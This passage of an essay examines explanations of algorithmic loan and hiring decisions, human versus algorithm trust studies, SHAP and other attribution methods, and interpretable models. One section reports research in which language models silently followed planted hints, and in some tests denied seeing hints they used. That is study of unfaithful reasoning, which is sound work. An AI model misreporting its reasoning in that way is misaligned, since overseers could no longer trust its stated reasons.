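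The example shows that investigators sometimes need a design explanation. Zerilli and colleagues were mostly concerned with the people a decision affects, and a refused applicant may have no use for that kind of explanation. But banks have to find and correct faults as well as answer applicants, so they need both kinds.

The second argument concerns systems that cannot be explained in terms of beliefs. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a classifier that recognises dogs in images using a formula that includes the seventh power of one pixel's value multiplied by the cube root of another's. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. A simpler model might approximate it, but nobody could tell whether the approximation was faithful. They conclude that only a design explanation is left. But a formula like this would explain nothing to a loan applicant, and the example seems a better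 argument for choosing a different model than for publishing the design.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's most convincing point is that engineers can inspect and change a network far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so people are more responsible for what their algorithms do than for what other people do. They also mention, without developing it, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. Both are reasons to expect more transparency from the network even if the officer is just as opaque.

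Zerilli and colleagues accept that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Otherwise, they want standards to depend on what is at stake rather than on who or what decides. They answer the worry that one algorithm can govern decisions about millions of people by pointing out that a supreme court can too. But standards based on stakes already require more of a model that every bank uses than of one officer in one branch, because an applicant whom the model misjudges can't get a different assessment at another bank. In practice, such standards would therefore often look like a double standard.

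### Reasons the officer can weigh

Baum and colleagues argue for explanations in a different way, without relying on what people usually demand from each other. A company can give April someone to blame by having a person make the final decision. But that person can be responsible for discriminating against her only if he is in a position to know that he is doing so.

In an example from Baum and colleagues, a human resources manager called Herbert ranks April among the top three applicants. She has excellent grades, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. A hiring system with a good accreditation leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with exactly these qualifications soon move to better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues consider his decision arbitrary whatever he decides. The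 system would be pointless if he could follow it only when its ranking matched his.

Baum and colleagues think that the system should give reasons as a human colleague would. If Herbert learned that it had predicted April would leave within a year, he could weigh this against her strengths. If he learned that her university and postcode counted against her, he could ask whether these were proxies for race. Babic and colleagues wanted banks to give reasons that justify a decision, even if those reasons did not produce it. Baum and colleagues want the considerations that did produce the recommendation, including any mistaken ones, because Herbert can't catch a mistake if the explanation replaces it with a more acceptable reason. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence suggests that human colleagues often fail to meet this standard.

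"Arbitrary" may be too strong a word for Herbert's choice, since he could phone April's former employers or ask a colleague to read the applications. He could also defer to the system if its record were much better than his, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. But they point out that the two records may be equally good, and that a record for choosing the best applicant is hard to establish. As with refused loans, nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

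### Trusting the whole arrangement

Most applicants will never assess the reasons for a network's decision themselves. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) therefore proposes asking whether people can trust the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology and the people and organisations that build, run and oversee it. Whether anyone can trust a machine by itself then matters less.

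In this account, trusting someone requires good reason to believe that they are competent and will act on one's behalf. A broker who earns a client a good return by investing in coal has still betrayed her if he knew she was committed to fighting climate change. But not everyone needs to understand the technology. A patient can trust a doctor, who trusts a technician, who presumably understands the diagnostic system's explanations. Von Eschenbach thinks this chain of trust also greatly weakens the complaint about double standards, because the patient gets reasons from a person, in ordinary language.

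The proposal describes well how people come to trust complicated technology, but it suits a hospital better than a bank. Doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. The applicant wants a loan, while the bank wants to avoid lending to people who won't repay, so the applicant has less reason to assume the officer is acting on her behalf.

A chain of trusted people also has the weakness Hardwig identified, which is that it depends on somebody in it having the evidence. Suppose the officer trusts the model because head office approved it, head office approved it because other banks use it, and the other banks bought it because of the vendor's accuracy figures. The applicant hears that many experienced people trust the model, but by Goldman's reasoning, their combined confidence is no better evidence than the vendor's figures unless one of them has tested the model independently.

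## Do people trust algorithms and human experts differently?

A careful novice could use Goldman's kinds of evidence to choose between a mortgage adviser and a network. Psychologists have studied how people actually choose, and the two best-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while in the other, they gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

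### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play an admissions officer at a business school. For each real past applicant, participants saw eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group first saw how the model did on 15 applicants, another saw how their own forecasts did, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

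Using the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, and when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. In the ranking task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

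Across five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both the model's and a human's results saw the model do better. These people were still less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. Four of the studies allowed this comparison, and in one of them the difference could have been due to chance.

People were less forgiving of the model's errors than of their own. In the admissions study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing some confidence in the model may have been reasonable, since its forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average, but it was unreasonable to bet on a forecaster with larger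 errors.

If a bank wants its officers' trust in the model to be warranted, the officers need to learn which borrowers repaid. But learning this may lead them to rely on their own judgement again, even when it is worse than the model's.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move toward advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The weight they gave the advice is

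(first guess − final guess) / (first guess − advice).

Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. The weight a person gave the advice is how far they moved toward it from their first guess, so someone who went from 183 pounds to 173 gave it a weight of 50 percent. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 45 percent, while those who thought it came from earlier participants gave it 30 percent. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged the earlier participants' guesses.

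The pattern also appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs (37 versus 21 percent) and how much one stranger would like another (38 versus 26 percent). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the experiment about strangers, and on average they expected people to give human advice more weight.

People can prefer algorithms and still use them too little. In another experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one person's guess, while the algorithm drew on guesses from 314 people. Logg and colleagues calculate that the best weight would have been 50 percent for the single person and 100 percent for the algorithm. Participants actually gave them 24 and 34 percent, which was 26 points too low for the person and 66 points too low for the algorithm.

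### Why both results can be true

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew about the algorithm's errors | Some groups saw them, and these groups turned away from it | Nothing |
| Human alternative | Usually the participant's own forecast | Usually other participants |
| Measure | An all-or-nothing bet | Usually the weight given to advice |
| Tasks | Students' success, airline passengers | Body weight, songs, attraction, world events |

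The findings conflict mostly because people in some studies had seen the model make errors and people in others had not. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who knew nothing about the model's performance, either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 result as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, though it did not show that.

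Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone the model's results. They found that 88 percent of people bet on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 percent bet on it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment.

Expertise seems to reduce the use of advice from any source. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison used only three forecasts, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

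A loan officer is likely to underuse a model because he hears about the borrowers it approved who then defaulted, he compares it with his own judgement, and he has years of experience. Neither experiment matches the applicant's situation. She hasn't seen the model's errors, but her alternative to the model is a trained officer rather than an anonymous stranger.

### Which early findings survive

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of experiments on consumers, combines 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations. The average is a poor guide to any particular case, because a new experiment could plausibly find anything from strong aversion (−1.20) to strong appreciation (0.78), according to the accompanying *Descriptive Statistics*.

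Here too, aversion varied with the human alternative, averaging 0.27 standard deviations when the alternative was an expert, with none when it was a non-expert. This fits Logg and colleagues' results, since their advisers were ordinary participants, and suggests that the applicant would lean toward the officer. But the comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Aversion was also much weaker when the AI had limited autonomy (0.05) than when it had extensive autonomy (0.28), so applicants may object less to a score that an officer considers than to a model that decides alone.

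Aversion to algorithms has shrunk over time. It averaged 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those from 2020 onward. But the meta-analysis only covers studies published through 2023, so few of them can have used anything like a current language model.

Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) by Xin Qin and colleagues, covers 163 studies with 82,078 people and tries to predict whether people will prefer AI or humans. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. The second condition is more informative, since we would expect people to prefer whatever they think is more capable. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), patients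 often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate system for detecting skin cancer because they feel that their circumstances are unique. A loan applicant whose income fell during parental leave could feel the same way.

Later research also supports the effect of seeing mistakes. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report that trust in an AI system falls quickly after it makes errors, especially on tasks people consider easy. However, *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and finds a modest overall benefit of 0.23.

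### The illusion of understanding a doctor

One reason people prefer human experts may be that they think they understand them. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments that tested this with 2,699 people. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes the procedure for one of these experiments, which was about skin cancer. Participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin, and rated how well they understood the process. They then wrote an explanation of it and rated their understanding again.

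Writing the explanation significantly lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the dermatologist, but not their ratings for the algorithm. In early results from 2020, ratings fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the dermatologist and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. People already knew that they didn't understand the algorithm, but they had overestimated how well they understood the dermatologist. Psychologists call this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, and people also make it about mechanical devices and public policies.

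Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same illusion in three settings, with about 400 people in each. Some participants rated their understanding straight away, while others had to explain the process first.

| Decision-maker | Understanding rated straight away (1–7) | Understanding rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
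| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume another person does it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that predicting reoffending is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told others the opposite. Explaining the judge's process lowered felt understanding by 1.38 points among those who heard the task was easy, but by only 0.48 among those who heard it was hard. The manipulation made no reliable difference to the illusion of understanding the algorithm, presumably because people don't imagine themselves in its place.

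The illusion affects how much transparency people demand. In three further experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand less of it from humans than from algorithms. A bank might therefore receive many complaints that its network is a black box and few about its loan officers, even if applicants understand both equally badly. This difference is poor evidence that the officers are more transparent.

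This weakens one argument for requiring explanations only for algorithmic decisions but, like Nisbett and Wilson's results, it doesn't justify leaving those decisions unexplained. The experiments on the illusion also measured how well people *felt* they understood a decision-maker, and that feeling can be just as mistaken when the decision-maker is an algorithm.

Cadario and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to use an algorithm than to see a doctor because they felt they understood the algorithm less. A single diagram showing how the algorithm judges a mole by features such as asymmetry and colour made people more willing to use it and no less willing to see a doctor. In the early results, the diagram removed almost all of the gap in willingness between the two in one experiment but only about half in another, so the reluctance had other causes as well.

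They also tested the idea with Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. One version said only that the algorithm checks for cancerous moles, and people clicked on it 3.29 percent of the time. The other added that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones, and people clicked on it 6.36 percent of the time. Neither version gave the app's accuracy. The added explanation would presumably have attracted clicks to a bad app too, but this experiment did not test whether explanations can raise trust in systems that don't deserve it.

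### What people say and what they do

Everett and colleagues draw six principles from the psychology of trust in AI. People infer whether a system is trustworthy from whatever cues they have, so engineers cannot ensure trust by building a reliable system. Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct. Trust concerns morality as well as performance, and it varies with the system, the person and what that person stands to gain.

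People are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. A bank that surveys the customers whose loans it approved will therefore learn little from their satisfaction about whether its model is fair. Morality matters more to trust in some systems than in others. A preprint that Everett and colleagues cite compared 20 systems and found that perceived performance was the stronger indicator of trust in Google Maps, while perceived morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones.

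What people say about trust often doesn't predict what they do, and they may rely on AI less or more than their answers suggest. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but didn't use it. They also describe a preprint in which people in several cultures said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

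In other research, people favoured AI less in their choices than in their opinions. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people rated AI and human content about equally when they only had to evaluate it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. Similarly, the *Descriptive Statistics* show that from 2020 onward people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but their behavioural responses, which seem to include stated intentions, still favoured humans by 0.19 standard deviations. Studies that measured real behaviour found slightly less aversion to AI than the rest, though the difference could be chance.

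An applicant might therefore say in a survey that the bank's model is as good as an officer but still ask to see the officer. The moral-advice experiment also suggests that she might say she distrusts the model but still lower her estimate of what she can afford after seeing its score.

People may follow advice from language models too readily. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a study in which non-experts deferred to a language model's diagnostic help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which appears to describe the same study, says it included nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. The tool explained its reasoning in plain language, and it had much less influence on participants with more clinical training, though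 it still had some.

Both accounts describe people using AI, and neither includes a comparison group that received the same wrong diagnosis from a doctor. Patients might have deferred to a doctor just as readily. Like the national security professionals, the clinicians gave advice little weight. This made the professionals less accurate because much of the advice they ignored was good, but it helped the clinicians when the advice was wrong.

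## Do explanations show how the system reached its output?

The non-experts who deferred to a language model's wrong diagnoses could read its reasoning in plain language. But an explanation can support intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a model reasons, only if it is faithful to that reasoning. If a network refuses a loan applicant because of her postcode but the explanation cites her debts, the loan officer who reads it still doesn't know how the network reasons.

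An explanation method that is usually faithful solves only part of the problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if explanations are right 90 percent of the time, nobody can trust them or the model they describe. This seems too strict, since people sensibly use evidence that is right nine times out of ten. But an officer with 100 such explanations can't tell which ten or so are wrong, and in practice he rarely knows that the figure is 90 percent.

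### How SHAP divides up a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the attribution method that many lenders use. SHAP computes a Shapley value for each input. If the network's score is its estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay, the calculation starts from the average score of all applicants. It then fixes a given applicant's inputs one at a time, while the remaining inputs vary as they do among applicants in general. Fixing an input moves the average score up or down, and the input's Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible order.

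For a model with *n* inputs, let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the inputs in the set *S* have this applicant's values. The Shapley value of input *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. The second bracket is the change that adding *j* then causes.

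In an invented example, a model scores loan applicants on two inputs, income and debts, and the average score is 0.5. The average becomes 0.6 if we fix only income at one applicant's value, and 0.4 if we fix only debts at her value. Fixing both gives her actual score, 0.7.

| Order | Step for income | Step for debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 |
| Debts first | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
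| Average (Shapley value) | +0.2 | 0 |

The two values add up to 0.2, her score minus the average score. Shapley values always add up this way, a property called completeness.

Her debts get a value of zero even though they affect her score, because their two steps cancel out. People misread such zeros. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the results.

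Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only method in a broad class with a certain set of desirable properties. That is a good reason to use them to divide up a score, but it doesn't show that dividing up the score answers the question an applicant or officer has.

### Why a positive attribution doesn't mean "more is better"

Suppose income is the model's only input. An applicant who earns $40,000 gets a score of 0.6, and the average score is 0.5. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, whatever else is true of the model. The applicant would probably conclude that earning a little more would raise her score.

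Two models can both give her a score of 0.6 and have an average score of 0.5, so both produce the attribution +0.1. Yet a raise to $42,000 would help her under one model, increasing her score to 0.7, and hurt her under the other, lowering it to 0.4. Their averages can still match because the models can also differ at other incomes.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, the attribution for an input depends only on its own function. SHAP is one such method. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one, is another. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

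1. The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the cases used to compute the average include some outside the small range she is asking about.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways she wants to tell apart within that range, and that follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, a model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution. One can construct such a model by keeping its behaviour near her fixed and changing it elsewhere until the average gives the required attribution.

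It follows that no rule for reading attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. Let *a* be the success rate that a rule guarantees for models in which more income helps, and *b* the rate it guarantees for models in which more income hurts. Then

*a* + *b* ≤ 1.

A coin toss already recognises, on average, half of the harmful cases and half of the helpful ones, so its two rates sum to 1. A rule guaranteed to recognise 90 percent of the harmful cases can be guaranteed to recognise at most 10 percent of the helpful ones.

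The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about any particular bank's model. A lender could also avoid the second assumption by building a model whose score never falls as income rises. But then the applicant would know from that restriction that more income can't lower her score, and the attribution would add nothing on this point.

Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better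 on tabular data, though not reliably.

Their alternative is to query the model directly. An officer who wants to know what would happen at $42,000 can enter that figure and rerun the application. Broader questions take more runs. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms. That many runs is practical for a small credit network, but only for someone with access to it.

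Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) propose an easier test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other cases that the score alone left open. SHAP fails even this test if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, and no finite number of explanations changes that. SHAP passes if the recipient knows that the tree's depth is limited.

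Counterfactuals have a similar limitation. The closest counterfactual would be informative about any model, because it implies that the model refuses everyone whose details are closer to the applicant's. But the usual software finds a nearby approval, which may not be the nearest. Applicant 1272 learned that the network would approve her with a risk score of about 81 and certain other changes. If all she knows about the network is that it may be arbitrarily complicated, she can't infer that it would also approve her with a score of 82 and the same other changes.

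Both results concern what someone can infer with certainty, and most models that lenders use are less extreme than the worst cases mathematicians can construct. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much attributions reveal about ordinary models. They used the attributions from many cases to estimate the typical effect of each input value, then added these effects up and checked how well the sums matched the model's output on new cases. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, the sums based on SHAP accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the output. Those based on LIME accounted for about 54 percent, largely because LIME's numbers were on the wrong scale.

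A bank can learn a lot about a typical model's general behaviour from thousands of attributions. An applicant who has only her own attributions can infer much less, and she can't tell from them whether her case is typical.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often explain the same decision differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had run into such disagreements. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against the refusal under another. In tests, six methods disagreed more about German loan records, which had 20 inputs, than about criminal records, which had seven. Practitioners were also asked how they resolve disagreements, and in 86 percent of the answers they either relied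 on an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes close to the applicant, while SHAP divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. For the model that drops from 0.6 to 0.4 when income rises by $2,000, SHAP correctly gives income +0.1, and LIME could correctly give it a negative slope. The problem arises when the bank presents either number as "the effect of income". But this doesn't justify every disagreement, since some methods barely depend on the model.

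In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, reflect what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the network could only memorise them. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Two of the simpler methods passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, produced almost the same map after the researchers randomised the network. Its maps looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture, but they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network.

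Later work made the conclusions about particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. Passing is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since an explanation can change when the model changes and still describe it wrongly.

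Scores that rate the quality of explanations can mislead too. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six such scores got worse. Two of them, which rate explanations higher for concentrating on a few inputs, rated the intact version higher only about a third of the time.

All these failures can happen to a bank that is trying to be honest, and a dishonest bank can also design explanations that hide what its model uses.

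### The case for models that need no explaining

Rudin concludes that institutions should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is automatically faithful. A perfectly faithful explanation of an opaque model would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original model.

An explanation can imitate a model's decisions closely and still be wrong about how it makes them. Rudin's example is a model that uses people's age and criminal record to predict whether they will be arrested again. In American data both are correlated with race, so a simpler surrogate model could reproduce many of the predictions using race. Someone might then wrongly tell a defendant that the model predicted his arrest because he is Black. A surrogate for a loan model could likewise use an applicant's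 postcode when the loan model used only her income and debts.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data like loan applications. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent, but interpreting the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions much more. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. It takes more than 130 pieces of information but is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. With so many entries, a 1 percent typing error rate would leave mistakes in more than half of the forms.

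An interpretable model also makes it easier to account for facts it leaves out. COMPAS scores don't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that an applicant was on parental leave won't know how far to adjust her score if he can't see how the network uses her income.

Selbæk and Hammer reply that an institution can keep the more accurate model, explain it afterwards, and give up little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They base this on AUCs averaged over their datasets: 0.917 for the opaque models, 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up a curve for each input, and 0.895 for a predictor built only from SHAP attributions.

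These figures arguably support Rudin's argument as much as they weaken it. The opaque models do better because they use interactions between inputs, such as debts that matter more when income is low, and sums of separate effects can't show interactions. The bank's explanations would therefore leave out what makes the opaque model better. If the bank switched to the interpretable model, it would lose 0.017 of AUC and get an exact explanation of every score. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how many wrong refusals that difference represents, which a particular bank can't learn from an average over 13 datasets. In the IBM tutorial, the readable 36-term model was slightly more accurate than the network.

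Another reply is that an interpretable model isn't always available. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that some institutions depend on older systems they can't open or replace, so they can only add explanations afterwards. It also cites user studies in which people found a neural network with SHAP explanations explainable. This reply is weaker, because people would presumably also have found the edge-detector pictures explainable.

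Some critics of post-hoc explanations claim more than the evidence supports. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), they argue that any match between such an explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. But an explanation that matched only by chance would not account for 80 percent of the variation in a model's output. Not every explanation of an opaque model has to be partly false, either. Buijsman pointed out that a counterfactual can be correct but incomplete.

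Rudin's case is therefore strongest for decisions like the loan, where the data come in a table and the gain from an opaque model is small. It is weaker for scans and free text, although Rudin thinks even image models can be partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

### Whether a language model's written reasoning is its real reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A bank could have a model read a whole application, including the letter about parental leave, and keep the chain of thought on file. Unlike a letter based on SHAP values, this text comes from the system that makes the recommendation. But it may leave out what determined the recommendation, as people's accounts of their own choices often do.

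Miles Turpin and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin's team added cues to questions, such as a supposed expert's favoured answer. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Even these rates may be an improvement, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models. In tests described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models even wrote that they saw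 no hints in a question while using one.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may score differently.

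How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79 percent for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54 percent for the professor's suggestions and 36 percent for references to an earlier answer. This is a problem for a bank, because an officer's note that reads "probably a no" is more like the professor's suggestion than a stolen answer key.

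These percentages also depend heavily on how the texts are judged. Young had two automated systems judge the same texts. One accepted any passage that matched certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of language models. The other used a single language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For Qwen3.5-27B, the first system gave a rate of 98.9 percent and the second 68.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent under the stricter second system, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different criteria. We therefore can't learn much about a model from a single percentage unless we also know which hints and which judge were used.

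Reasoning models produce working text before they write an answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 88 percent of the working texts but only 29 percent of the answers. An applicant who receives only the final letter may therefore see much less than an auditor who can read the working text.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests measure the wrong thing, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if the hint only prompts the model to consider an answer and the written steps then lead to it. But a bank would still want to know that the officer's note had prompted the refusal.

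Other tests check whether the written steps affect the answer. Researchers can edit the text of the steps, or make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and see whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that the two kinds of faithfulness these tests measure are related but asymmetric, so success on one test is no substitute for the other.

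*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that written reasoning tends to reflect how a model reached its answer when the model can't do the task without it, and that models otherwise often keep writing long after they have settled on one. A model that has to add up 12 irregular payslips may need to write the sums down. But it can form an overall impression that an applicant is risky without writing anything, and any explanation it then writes may only make that impression look reasoned.

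### What each explanation can be trusted to show

*Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* proposes that developers of explanation methods publish contracts that specify when people can and cannot trust an explanation. For the loan, such contracts might look like this:

| Explanation | What the officer can trust it to show | What he would have to check another way |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model that makes the decision | How the inputs produced the score | Whether the model is accurate and fair |
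| SHAP values | How the gap between this score and the average divides among the inputs | Whether changing an input would raise or lower the score |
| LIME | Roughly how the score responds to small changes, if the simple formula fits well near this applicant | What larger changes would do |
| Counterfactual | One set of changes that this model would approve | Whether it would approve slightly different changes |
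| Similar past cases | Which earlier applicants the method matched to this one, and how the model classed them | Whether the model was right about them |
| Surrogate model | General trends in the model's decisions | Which inputs the model used, and why it refused this applicant |
| Written reasoning | Stated facts and steps that he can compare with the file | Whether something the text leaves out changed the answer |

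The bank can do several of these checks by changing one thing, such as removing the officer's note, and running the application again. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the bank would have to run both versions several times before concluding that the note affected the answer.

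## Do explanations raise trust in systems that do not deserve it?

A loan officer may trust a network more after reading an explanation of its score, even if the explanation misrepresents how the network produced that score. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to measure trust and compare systems that deserve it with systems that don't, but many experiments only measure trust.

### What a trust score measures

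Some researchers measure trust by asking participants about it directly. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), participants rated the statement "I trust the autonomous system" on a seven-point scale after each scenario, and answered a longer set of questions after every third one. Longer questionnaires combine answers about several things that researchers associate with trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used one that covers a system's reliability, but also how familiar it feels and how readily the person trusts automation in general. The total score rose with all three formats of explanation. Familiarity and general readiness to trust were among the parts that rose, although neither has much to do with how well the particular system works.

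Other researchers count how often people follow a system's advice, or measure willingness to delegate by asking people whether they would let the system make the next decision for them. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,156 studies that measured trust, variously defined as an attitude, a belief, an intention or a behaviour. They complain that this variety makes findings hard to compare.

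A rise in any of these measures doesn't show that the trust is warranted, because it looks the same whether the network is right 95 percent of the time or 60 percent. To distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust, a researcher also has to vary the system's quality, as in the manipulation test Jacovi and colleagues proposed.

### A weak correlation across 90 studies

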